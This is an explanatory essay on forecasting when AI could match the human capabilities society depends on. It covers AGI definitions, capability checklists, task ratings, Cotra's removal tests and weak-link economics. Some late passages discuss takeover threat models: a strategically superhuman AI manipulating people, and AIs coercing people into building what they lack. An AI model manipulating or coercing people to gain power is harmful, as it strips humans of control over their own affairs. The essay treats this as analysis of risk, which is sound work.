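# When could AI match the human capabilities that society depends on?

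## What is being asked?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as reading a contract or writing a program. Most of its recent progress has come from large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and can then write, solve problems and answer questions. Developers increasingly run these models as agents, which work through long tasks on their own and use other software. Engineers also use related models to control robots, so that AI can act on physical objects as well as text. As these systems have improved, researchers, companies and governments have begun to ask when machines could take over the work everyone depends on.

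People usually discuss this question in terms of artificial general intelligence (AGI). But as Aguilera Briones (2026) points out in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, the same system can count as AGI under one definition and not under another, so some of the disagreement over whether AGI has arrived is about what the term means. Asking about the particular human abilities that society depends on is more concrete.

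A load-bearing capability is something people can do whose loss, if nothing replaced it, would make an important function of society fail or shrink sharply. The term has no agreed technical definition, and there is no standard list of such capabilities. Second Thoughts' 2025 essay *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?* criticizes people in AI for predicting machines that can do everything humans do without having worked out what humans do. The essay begins a list of jobs ranging from advice nurse to chief executive, but it acknowledges that the list has large gaps and includes only paid jobs with little physical work.

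Repairing a power grid is clearly a capability that society depends on. Storms bring down lines, transformers burn out, and crews find and fix the faults. If the crews disappeared and nothing replaced them, the grid would run until there were too many faults to route power around. Water pumps, refrigeration and hospitals would then fail too, once their backup generators ran out of fuel.

A capability counts here if society depends on it, however hard or easy it is to learn. Pole-vaulting is harder to learn than many jobs that society depends on, and almost nobody can do it well. But if everyone lost the ability tomorrow, athletes and fans would miss it and essential services would keep running. A robot's skill at pole-vaulting therefore doesn't affect the date when AI could match the capabilities that matter here, unless the same balance turns out to be what a line worker needs at the top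 of a pole.

Signing a court judgment is a disputed case. Society depends on courts because without them nobody could enforce a contract against an unwilling party. An AI system might research the law and draft the ruling as well as a judge does. But a judgment binds people partly because of who gave it and who must answer for it, so one signed by a machine may not bind them, however good the draft. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *what will remain for people to do* names two obstacles of this kind: "preference limits", where customers want a human to provide the service, and "moral limits", where a task may need a person to exercise moral judgment.

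Forecasters have mostly avoided the question of whether some tasks require a human. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023 and told them to ignore any aspect of a task for which being human is an advantage in itself, giving jury service as the example. If a human judge's signature is essential to a ruling, asking when AI could match a judge is a harder question than the one the survey asked.

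### Four choices hidden in the question

Any forecast of when AI will match human capabilities depends on four choices, which many people make without noticing. These choices can change the answer substantially. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress and edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, wrote there in 2026 that among people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast.

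**All capabilities, or most?** *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median forecasts gave a 50% chance that AI could automate 90% of human tasks within 25 years and 99% within 50, so going from most tasks to nearly all doubled the forecast time. The survey counted only tasks that people are paid to do, which excludes most of the work of raising children, arguably as important to society as any other work.

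Saying that AI matches or exceeds people requires specifying which people. Aguilera Briones observes that "better than the average human" leaves open which humans, at which tasks and under what conditions. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult as its yardstick and adapts tests of human cognition to measure AI systems against it. The paper explicitly distinguishes its target, human-level AI, from "economy-level" AI, and it leaves out physical skills. Most well-educated adults cannot design a chip or rewire a substation. Society depends on specialists for such work, so the sensible comparison is with the people who do each job now.

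**The answer depends partly on how much the AI is allowed to cost.** A robot that repaired power lines at twenty times the cost of a crew would not put existing crews out of work, but it would be well worth buying in a country that had lost its crews. Grace and colleagues required machines to do the work "better and more cheaply" than people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports on a standing panel of experts and proven forecasters, allows an AI system to cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

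Forecasts differ in whether AI must only be able to do the work or must already be doing it. Grace and colleagues instructed respondents to their 2023 survey to "Think feasibility, not adoption." They counted an individual task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could, in under a year, build AI to do it, whether or not any laboratory wanted to, so the AI need not exist yet. At the other extreme, in an earlier post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposed forecasting self-sufficient AI, which would already have to be installed throughout the industries that keep it running.

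Some widely used definitions settle these choices as follows.

| Definition | How much of the work | How well | At what price | Ability or use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI in OpenAI's charter, as quoted on Planned Obsolescence | Most economically valuable work | Better than humans | Not stated | Ability, by implication |
| High-level machine intelligence, in Grace and colleagues | Every task | Better than human workers | Below the cost of human workers | Ability |
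| AGI, in Forecasting Research Institute | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Better than a professional at the 90th percentile | Up to five times the cost of human labour | On sale |
| AGI, in Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten areas of cognition | As well as a well-educated adult, or better | Not stated | Ability |

Of the four, only high-level machine intelligence has to include repairing the power grid. A system could meet any of the others even if humans still had to do all the repairs on power lines.

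### Capability, deployment and transformation

The last choice, between ability and use, deserves a finer scale, and Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, supply one. Their review of the forecasting literature, which the American policy research organisation RAND published in April, separates three stages:

- **Capability** begins when a system with the ability first exists, probably inside the company that made it. Outsiders may not know, and even the company may struggle to confirm a broad real-world ability by laboratory tests.
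- **Deployment** begins when widely used products or workflows include the ability, though its wider effects have yet to appear.
- **Transformation** of society begins when the effects become measurable on a significant scale, for instance in productivity, in labour markets or in the balance of power between states.

For grid repair, capability might mean a robot that replaces a failed insulator in a test yard without help. Deployment would mean utilities sending such robots out after ordinary storms. Transformation would mean utilities employing far fewer line workers or restoring power much sooner. How long each step takes is a separate and disputed question. Distinguishing the stages resolves some disagreements. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. They may both be right,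 because computer scientists tend to forecast capability and economists tend to forecast transformation.

The review states that language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) did the primary drafting, while people directed, reviewed and fact-checked the text. It also reports that they corrected invented citations and conflated concepts in the drafts. Compared with the original sources, the review is mostly accurate. It correctly gives the 2023 survey's dates for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (2047) and the "full automation of labour" (2116), as well as the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues gave two OpenAI models.

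The review is less reliable on what the survey asked. It says full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability, but Grace and colleagues asked when machines "could be built" to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and told respondents to disregard adoption. The review also defines the survey's high-level machine intelligence using older wording from a different study, about carrying out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The survey's own definition said "every" rather than "most", and "better" rather than "at least as well". A reader who relied on the review would take 2116 for a date of deployment, and could take 2047 for the date of a much easier achievement than the one the survey described.

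### How to read a forecast

A careful forecast of this kind spreads probabilities over the years. In an invented example, a forecaster tells a power company that there is a 10% chance that machines will be able to repair its whole network without people by 2035, a 50% chance by 2050 and an 80% chance by 2080. A curve through those points is a cumulative distribution, which gives, for each year, the probability that the event has happened by then. If *T* is the year of the event, the curve is *F*(*t*) = P(*T* ≤ *t*).

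Her median date is 2050, the year at which the curve reaches 50%. She thinks it is as likely to come by then as to come later or never, which is different from predicting that it will happen in 2050. The 20% left over after 2080 includes the possibility that it never comes. Subtraction gives the chance for any period, so the chance that it comes between 2035 and 2050 is 50 − 10 = 40%. A colleague with the same median might allow only a 1% chance by 2035 and so, unlike her, would not tell the company to start preparing now.

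Some forecasts are conditional. If the company asked her for the even-odds year assuming that the event will happen by 2080, she would name an earlier year, even though her beliefs hadn't changed. She gives 80% to arrival by 2080, so her conditional median is the year when her original curve reaches half of that, 40%, which is before 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute publishes its AGI dates on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100, so they are earlier than unconditional dates would be.

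Group forecasts need even more care, because averaging can hide disagreement. Grace and colleagues took three pairs of a year and a probability from each researcher, fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each set, and averaged the curves year by year. If one person gives 90% by 2050 and another gives 10%, the average is 50%, so 2050 becomes the group's median date even though neither person thinks the odds are even. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the same data and found this kind of split on full automation of labour by 2080 or by 2100, with one large cluster of respondents near zero and another near certainty. He recommends never reducing such results to the median year, and giving at least two points on the curve along with the range of expert opinion.

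A forecast also needs resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether the event has happened. The power company could require only that a robot repair one live line unaided, or it could require a full year in which no human touches the network or steers a machine by remote control. The same forecaster would give dates many years apart for these two criteria. Criteria that anyone can check tend to be narrower than the idea behind them, and Sarma and colleagues suspect that this makes the dates on public forecasting platforms earlier.

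### Why people ask

Many people ask because of their jobs. For them, price and actual use matter, since an employer will not replace a worker with a machine that costs more or that no one has made to work in the business. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) argues that evaluations of AI should include the factors beyond capability that govern real-world deployment. Its author had been writing about how lawyers and journalists should adapt, and remarks that software engineers and AI researchers faced the question first.

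Others are concerned with bargaining power. Line workers have leverage when they strike because the grid depends on them, and a government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to keep them reasonably content. The position paper *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* argues that economies and states stay in line with human preferences partly because they depend on human participation, and that people could lose this influence as AI replaces them, without any sudden seizure of power. Their leverage could weaken before anyone loses a job, because an employer who could bring in machines, even expensive ones, has less to fear from a strike.

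A smaller group wants to know whether AI could manage without people. Cotra asks because she studies whether AI systems could take over the world, and systems that wiped out humanity while they still needed it would also destroy themselves. The answer to this question depends on whether AI can do every essential task, and hardly at all on whether machines are cheaper than people. AI systems that could do everything except maintain the power supply to their chips would stop working when the power failed.

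## How could one test whether people are still needed?

To test whether AI can replace people, researchers have mostly either checked AI systems for human mental abilities or listed the tasks in a job and judged how many AI can do. Ajeya Cotra has instead proposed a thought experiment in which everyone who works in an industry vanishes and we estimate how much the remaining machines would produce. The same AI system can seem close to replacing people on one of these tests and far from it on another.

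### Checking mental abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues based their definition of AGI on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human cognition. Psychologists derived this theory from over a century of work on which mental test scores tend to rise and fall together. It divides intelligence into broad abilities, such as reasoning, and many narrower ones, such as working out a rule from examples. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad areas, gave each 10 points, and described the tasks an AI would have to do to earn them. An AI with all 100 points would count as an AGI.

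| Area | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predicting what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Correcting typing errors | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solving problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Fitting a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Adding a number to a short list and then reversing it | 2 | 4 |
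| Long-term memory storage | Recalling an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil; not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognising a shape after rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, copying and calculating quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models. Newer systems have overtaken GPT-5, so its score of 57% is a poor guide to the best AI now. The Center for AI Safety, where Hendrycks works, also runs a public dashboard that tracks progress towards AGI on this definition, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*.

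The definition describes tasks and doesn't depend on a fixed set of questions, so anyone can redo the grading. The lack of fixed questions also makes it harder for a company to raise its score by training on the answers, but it means two graders can disagree about whether an AI has passed.

The total can be misleading. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system could score 90% with no long-term memory, and would then work like someone with amnesia. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights because an AI with 90% of the marks for speed gets nine points even if it retains nothing from one session to the next. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes replacing the average with a measure that exposes weak areas. The simplest candidate is probably the geometric mean (multiply the ten scores and take the tenth root), but that would give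 GPT-5 an overall score of zero because it scored zero for storing memories, which seems no more informative than 57%. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, recommend looking at the gaps one at a time. They expected ordinary engineering to close most of them, but thought long-term memory would need a breakthrough.

Even the full set of ten scores doesn't show whether people are still needed. An AI that plans grid repairs but cannot form lasting memories could still keep notes on which lines are weak and read them every morning. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. That may be true, but if the notes were good enough to keep the power on, the utility could manage without a human planner even though the AI would score zero for memory.

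The checklist can also make AI look readier than it is. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory abilities from the human theory. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory but gives sensory and motor ability half the weight in its generality score, so an AI that earned nothing for them could score at most 50%. Aguilera Briones notes that the checklist excludes autonomous agency, and that Hendrycks and colleagues don't state whether an AI may wait for a prompt. A grid operator, for example, needs someone to notice a downed line without being asked.

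High scores may not carry over to messier work either. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that strong results on well-known tests are not enough to show general intelligence. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president suggested that people might look back on the model as the first AGI. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments, but only 62.7% without special supporting software, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The benchmark's organisers said that even a near-perfect score would not prove that Astra was an AGI, because the puzzles, unlike the real world, are closed and predictable.

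Hendrycks and colleagues don't offer their score as a forecast of automation. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for AI that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. They say it could arrive before or after AGI.

### Listing the tasks

Economists who study automation usually start with the work people do. In the United States they use O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 jobs and the tasks and skills each involves. They can then judge which tasks AI can do and work out what share of a job or of the economy it could cover.

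In Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), Denain, Kwon and Ho tried to do this for AI research and found the O\*NET database far too coarse. The closest job in it is "Computer and Information Research Scientists". The first of that job's 15 tasks is, roughly, analysing problems and finding solutions that involve hardware or software, which covers almost everything such a person does.

They therefore wrote their own list, drawing on published research and brainstorming. It has over sixty tasks in six categories, which follow the cycle of research at a leading AI company. The category "Run", for instance, covers monitoring runs, keeping large computer clusters healthy, and keeping the service to users stable. Monitoring runs means watching a model while it trains or takes a test, catching problems as they appear and getting the run back on course. Whenever AI seemed likely to automate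 the parts of a task at very different times, they split it up. They then rated how far current AI automates each task:

- **0:** AI adds nothing.
- **1:** AI is occasionally handy, for looking something up or polishing a text, but the work goes on as before.
- **2:** AI speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything.
- **3:** AI does large parts under close direction, and a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces.
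- **4:** AI does most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves.
- **5:** AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement.

The scale is more useful than a yes or no. If an AI drafts the whole restoration plan after a storm and an engineer checks and approves it, the task rates a 4, and the utility still needs the engineer. The need for a person more or less disappears only at 5, and only for that task.

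Judging the whole job from the ratings is harder. If 59 of 60 tasks rate a 5 and the last one rates a 0, the average is 4.9, but depending on what the last task is, people may be nearly irrelevant or the whole process may stop without them. Epoch AI's researchers acknowledge that predicting when AI research would take off on its own would require knowing which tasks have to be automated first. They also describe their ratings as quite subjective.

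Another weakness is that a task list describes how people do the work, which may not be how AI would do it. The researchers give the example of writing a memo to summarise results, which AIs might not need if they have other ways of informing each other. A list for line crews would include checking each other's safety harnesses, which a robot crew could skip. AI might even make research progress by methods that look nothing like human ones, and the list would miss that progress.

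In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd discusses a definition on which AGI exists when an employer would prefer the AI to a human for almost any job. He thinks that AI clearly does not yet meet this standard. Considering whole jobs helps to capture work that no list mentions, because employers care about that work too. But employers fill one position at a time, and colleagues cover for a new hire's weaknesses. An AI could be the better choice for each individual position, and a company that put AI in all of them could still fail because no people would be left to cover for the AI's weaknesses.

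### Removing everyone at once

Cotra's removal test deals with this problem by taking away all the people in a sector together. On Planned Obsolescence she applies it to farming. If no human could do any farm work, tractors and combine harvesters would stand idle, output would fall by 100%, and people would starve as surely as they would have a thousand years ago. She argues that the same is true of every major sector, and always has been. She then defines three thresholds that a sector could cross:

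- **Adequacy** is the first time that machines alone can produce anything, so that removing the people costs less than 100% of output.
- **Parity** is the first time that removing the AIs would cost more output than removing the people.
- **Supremacy** is the first time that removing the people would raise output.

Let *Y* be the output of people and AI together, *M* the output of the machines without people, and *P* the output of the people without AI. Removing the people reduces output by a fraction 1 − *M*/*Y*, and removing the AI reduces it by 1 − *P*/*Y*. The sector reaches adequacy when *M* > 0, parity when *M* > *P*, and supremacy when *M* > *Y*.

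The share of output lost without machines and the share lost without people need not add up to 100%. People and machines mostly produce things together, so a farm that would lose 90% of its output without machines could lose far more than 10% without people. Cotra thinks that yields would probably fall by well over 90% without modern farm machinery, and they would fall by 100% without people, which makes more than 190% in total. The same tonne of wheat counts towards both losses, because it took both a driver and a combine harvester to bring it in. If people and machines worked separate fields and never helped each other, the losses would add up to exactly 100%. If people alone could produce 80% of the output and machines alone could also produce 80%, each loss would be 20%, and the total would be only 40%.

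Here is how line repair in one region might cross the three thresholds. The figures are invented monthly repair counts, assuming there is always enough damage to work on. When the people lose their AI and its robots, they keep their trucks and ordinary tools.

| Stage | People and AI together | AI and robots alone | People without AI | Change if people go | Change if AI goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
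| Before adequacy | 1,000 | 0 | 900 | −100% | −10% |
| Adequacy | 1,200 | 60 | 900 | −95% | −25% |
| Parity | 2,000 | 1,000 | 900 | −50% | −55% |
| Past parity | 3,000 | 2,400 | 900 | −20% | −70% |
| Supremacy | 3,600 | 3,780 | 900 | +5% | −75% |

Before adequacy, AI helps only with planning. At adequacy, robots can fix a few simple faults without help, but a region that relied on them alone would still gradually lose power. At parity, people are still better at many parts of the job, and output would halve without them. At supremacy, people get in the way, perhaps because the robots can work on live lines but have to shut off the power whenever a person is up a pole. Cotra's own example of supremacy is chess, where a human partner can at best avoid doing harm by deferring to the computer on every move.

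Cotra had earlier defined the full automation of AI research as the point when the leading AI company could dismiss all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. She calls the figure pretty arbitrary. This threshold is somewhat beyond parity, at about the same level as line repair in the fourth row.

The point at which machines reach parity depends on the tools and skills people have left. If the crews in the example lost their trucks and cranes along with the AI, they might manage only 100 repairs, and machines would reach parity with far less ability. If utilities stopped training line workers, and the crews' output without AI fell from 900 repairs to 400, robots capable of 500 would reach parity without having improved.

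The main problem with removal tests is that nobody will run one on a whole sector. Cotra doubts that anyone will be able to tell when AI research first reaches adequacy, because no company would hand its research over to AIs that could barely do it. When she proposed the thresholds, she guessed that AI agents left alone with the work would get badly stuck and progress would stop within weeks. But she allowed that tens of thousands of them, writing huge amounts of terrible code, might move the field forward a little over several years. An estimate like this is a judgement, and test scores and task ratings are some of the better evidence to base it on.

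The result also depends on how output is measured and how long the people are gone. Without crews, the number of repairs would drop to zero at once, while the supply of electricity would fall more slowly. A removal test for one sector also leaves people in other sectors at work. Robots could repair every fault in the region and still depend on people elsewhere to make the transformers.

### If no people were left anywhere

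Cotra focuses on two sectors, AI research and AI production, because she expects them to set the pace for all the others. Production covers everything needed to make and run AI, including chips, the factories that make them, those factories' suppliers, and power plants. Each sector has three thresholds, making six milestones in all, and she has put a date on each. She argues that supremacy in AI production would require such a wide range of physical skills that people would by then be useless in almost any contest with a physical result, such as mining ore or launching something into space.

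The idea of self-sufficient AI extends the removal test to every person in every sector. Cotra defines it on Planned Obsolescence as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, robots and industry they need, that could go on making copies of itself indefinitely if all humans suddenly died. Just to keep running, the AIs would have to repair the power supply and the buildings and replace worn-out parts. They could run some extra copies by making their software more efficient, but beyond that they would need more hardware, which means mining pure quartz, making silicon wafers, etching chips, and building new data centres and power stations. Over longer periods they would have to find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with pollution from their own industry, and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

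Self-sufficiency is harder to achieve than adequacy in AI production. Machines that made ten chips a month without people would be adequate, but if a thousand chips wore out each month, the AI population would shrink to nothing. Self-sufficient AI also differs from what Hendrycks and colleagues call "Self-Sustaining AI", which can run indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence. A program that earned money online and used it to rent computers might meet that description, but it would stop working soon after people stopped running those computers.

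Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which AIs and robots do most of the work, people do occasional tasks, and nobody is sure how replaceable those people are. A weaker but more useful measure for that period would be the smallest number of people, chosen for their skills, who could keep an AI population of a given size running. Self-sufficiency is the point at which this number reaches zero. Forecasters could track the number as it fell, which might be from several million to 50,000 and then to 300, whereas self-sufficiency has either arrived or it hasn't. The size of the AI population has to stay fixed, since a larger one would need more people even with the same technology. The count should also include the people who feed, house and treat the workers, unless machines do that too.

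Even if the count is low, the remaining people can still be important. Suppose only 300 specialists can service the machines that print circuits onto chips. Every AI in the world would depend on them in the long run, and they could bargain for almost anything, at least until an AI learned the job.

### Load-bearing for what?

A removal test needs a measure of output, so whoever runs it has to decide what they want to keep going. Farming is a small part of a rich country's economy by value of sales, but it may matter more than anything else for human survival. It matters for making more AI only while people, who need to eat, make the chips. Many patients would die without nursing, but a population of AIs with no humans around would not need it. So AI could become self-sufficient without any machine growing food, and machines could feed and nurse everyone while people still had to make all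 the chips.

Winning conflicts is different because an AI could use people to do it. Ben Weinstein-Raun argues in *Not all capabilities will be created equal* that those who worry about AI wiping out or displacing humanity should concentrate on strategic ability. He proposes watching for "strategically superhuman" agents, which would be better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. The relevant skills are those of top chief executives, military officers and statesmen, including predicting what others will do, persuading and manipulating them, building coalitions, and planning and gathering resources over years. Such an agent wouldn't need to be good at everything, because it could pay people to do things it couldn't, such as solving a Rubik's Cube. By the same reasoning, people wouldn't be safe from such an AI just because robots can't yet repair power lines,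 since it could hire line workers.

Weinstein-Raun claims that AI agents will pose no existential risk until they match humans at strategy, and will probably pose one soon after. He would consider humanity to have lost as soon as someone created an agent that surpassed humans at strategy, if its goals were not compatible with human interests and people could not enforce limits on it. People might survive for a while, but they would no longer decide what happened.

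Weinstein-Raun himself acknowledges that this milestone is as vague as AGI, but he thinks it comes closer to the central problem. One commenter pointed out that if AI tools make people better at strategy, an agent has to beat people who have those tools, and it might never do so however powerful AI became. Weinstein-Raun accepts that the standard would shift, and notes that human strategic capacity changes anyway, as it did when someone invented crowdfunding. Another commenter doubted that an agent running on a laptop with little money could mean that humanity had lost. The reply was that such an agent doesn't qualify, because it must have the resources to act on the scale of the most capable human groups.

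That reply preserves the definition but makes it harder to test. An examiner would have to assess the agent's money, access and allies as well as its skill, and find a way to score the best human groups for comparison. The charge of vagueness seems fair. Even so, his main point is hard to dispute, and Cotra accepts something close to it. She thinks AIs could plausibly take over the world while still relying on people for key physical tasks, and manipulate or coerce people into building whatever they lacked.

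Someone worried about AI takeover should watch both strategic ability and self-sufficiency, since AIs could take power before they could survive alone. Most other purposes call for a measure other than strategic ability. A developer who wants to know what to fix will learn more from the checklist than from an estimate for a whole industry, because it shows specific gaps, such as a zero for memory. A line worker wondering whether to retrain needs a task list and some idea of what the machines will cost. A government that wants to know whether its people could eat and keep warm without human workers needs a removal test that includes suppliers and measures output in food and heat. This test also most closely matches the question of when AI could take over the capabilities that society depends on. Unfortunately, it has the least direct evidence, because people still work in nearly every sector.

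## Why does it matter so much whether the question says "all" or "most"?

AI could match most human capabilities without matching the hardest ones, so a forecast about all of them depends on the last one AI matches, which may come decades after the others. That capability may also matter far more than its share of the work suggests, because many kinds of production stop when a single step is missing.

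### The date of the last capability

Suppose society depends on *n* capabilities, and AI matches the first in year *T*₁, the second in year *T*₂, and so on. The date for all of them is the latest of the separate dates:

*T* = max(*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ)

If AI matches nine capabilities in 2032 and the tenth in 2060, "most" arrives in 2032 and "all" in 2060.

Nobody knows when AI will match each capability, so a forecaster has to combine probabilities. If ten capabilities each have a 50% chance of being matched by 2035, and the ten are independent, the chance that AI matches all of them by then is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. The chance that it matches at least six, which is one reading of "most", is about 38%. If the ten are perfectly correlated, so that AI matches either all of them by 2035 or none, both chances are 50%. For a 50% chance of matching all ten independent capabilities, each would need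 a chance of about 93%.

The median date for "all" can therefore depend on the late end of each separate forecast, which is the part forecasters usually think about least. The forecaster who advised the power company gave machines a 50% chance of repairing its network by 2050 and an 80% chance by 2080. If society depended on ten independent capabilities with the same odds, the chance of machines matching all ten by 2080 would be about 11%.

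In practice, the dates when AI matches different human capabilities are partly linked. Developers use one general method, training large models on large amounts of data, for writing, programming, recognising images and controlling robots, so improving the method can bring many dates forward together. AI that sped up AI research would do the same, and a war that cut off the supply of chips would push many dates back. Other causes affect one capability at a time. A better language model doesn't give a robot a more durable hand, and data on how surgeons operate may be scarce even when data on programming is plentiful. The checklist scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 fit this pattern. Seven of the ten rose, some steeply, while memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not improve.

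A partial link between the capabilities' arrival dates can greatly raise the chance of getting all ten by a given year. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone finds a much better general method by 2035. Each capability has a 90% chance of arriving by then with the method and a 10% chance without it. Each still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of getting all ten is about 17%, compared with 0.1% if they arrived independently. These figures are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how strongly the real dates are linked.

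The independent calculation can also mislead, because a forecaster can make "all" look as unlikely as she likes by lengthening the list. If she split the same ten capabilities into a hundred smaller ones and gave each a 50% chance, the joint chance would be almost zero. But dividing line repair into ten parts doesn't make it any harder, so the parts must either have better odds than the whole or be closely linked to each other.

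*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models one such link, in which data from one task helps to automate others. In the model, these spillovers shape the early path of automation but don't prevent it from slowing down toward the end. Even in the version where machines eventually take over every task, the share of tasks that people do shrinks as a power law, so each halving takes longer than the one before. This result comes from a mathematical model, not a measurement, but it is a reason to doubt that the last tasks will be automated as fast as the first.

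### Weak links in production

In 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart after a rubber seal called an O-ring failed in one of its boosters. The economist Michael Kremer later named a theory of production after the seal, because in many kinds of work one bad part ruins the whole. Economists also call this the problem of weak links, and it may help explain why productivity has not kept pace with computing power. Charles Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), points out that people have about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive.

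A simple way to model weak links is to set output equal to the harmonic mean of the productivities of the tasks. For ten equally important tasks with productivities *x*₁ to *x*₁₀,

*Y* = 10 / (1/*x*₁ + 1/*x*₂ + … + 1/*x*₁₀)

If every task has a productivity of 1, output is 1. If AI's productivity then becomes unlimited at nine of the ten tasks while a person does the tenth as before, nine of the fractions fall to zero, the last stays at 1, and output rises to 10. This tenfold gain is large, but it is the limit, because improving the machines at those nine tasks adds nothing more. If the person then leaves and no machine can do the tenth task, output falls to zero.

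This sector would not even have reached adequacy under Cotra's removal test. A job would also fall short if robots did 99% of it but the last 1% was essential and only people could do it.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, derive a more general version. Let *s* be the share of current spending that goes to the tasks AI will do without limit. Let σ be the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and output rises by a factor of

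(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The harmonic mean is the case where σ = 0.5. Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3, which makes the bottleneck tighter. The formula gives these multiples of current output:

| Share of work AI does without limit | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
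| 100% | Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited |

In the first column, going from automating a third of the work to automating 99% of it raises output about sixfold, and automating the last 1% removes the limit on output. Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to software, which makes up about 2% of the American economy. Unlimited software would add about 2% to output if σ is 0.5, and less if it is 0.3.

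Much depends on σ, and the evidence for it is indirect. Jones and Tonetti use estimates of how easily machines replace workers in general, which range from about 0.3 to 0.7, and regard these as an upper limit for σ. They also note that the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even as computing power grew enormously, as we would expect if abundant computing made the other inputs the scarce ones. But these figures come from an economy in which people were always available for the remaining tasks, so using them to predict what happens when there is an unlimited supply of machines for nearly every task is a long extrapolation.

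Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future, both with every task eventually automated and with a few essential tasks that always need people. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, income becomes infinite before 2060 (meaning the model no longer describes anything), unless some essential tasks always need people. If machines instead keep improving at the pace seen across American business since 1950, average income in 2060 is only 13% above its current trend, and the two paths look the same for about 75 years. For decades, then, it could be impossible to tell from growth statistics whether machines would eventually do everything or only almost everything.

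The simulations come from a preliminary draft and use some rough data. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool to estimate what share of tasks machines had taken over in each period, a step they call "heroic". Halving the tool's estimates of the pace of automation cuts their lower bound on how much faster machines improve than people from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

Critics also dispute the pace. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because he expects automation to come earlier than Charles Jones does. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks economists and AI optimists differ largely because economists believe weak links seriously constrain growth. Part of this disagreement is about when the last weak links will be automated, since growth explodes in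 Jones and Tonetti's own model once machines can do every task.

### People move to the bottleneck

The tenfold limit assumes that the people who used to do the other nine tasks stop working, but they could help with the tenth instead. If ten equally skilled people had one task each, and nine of them joined the tenth, productivity on the remaining task would rise tenfold and output would rise a hundredfold. Similarly, in *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, the tasks AI cannot do hold back output less when workers move to them faster. But an accountant cannot quickly retrain to repair power lines, so the real gain would probably fall between tenfold and a hundredfold.

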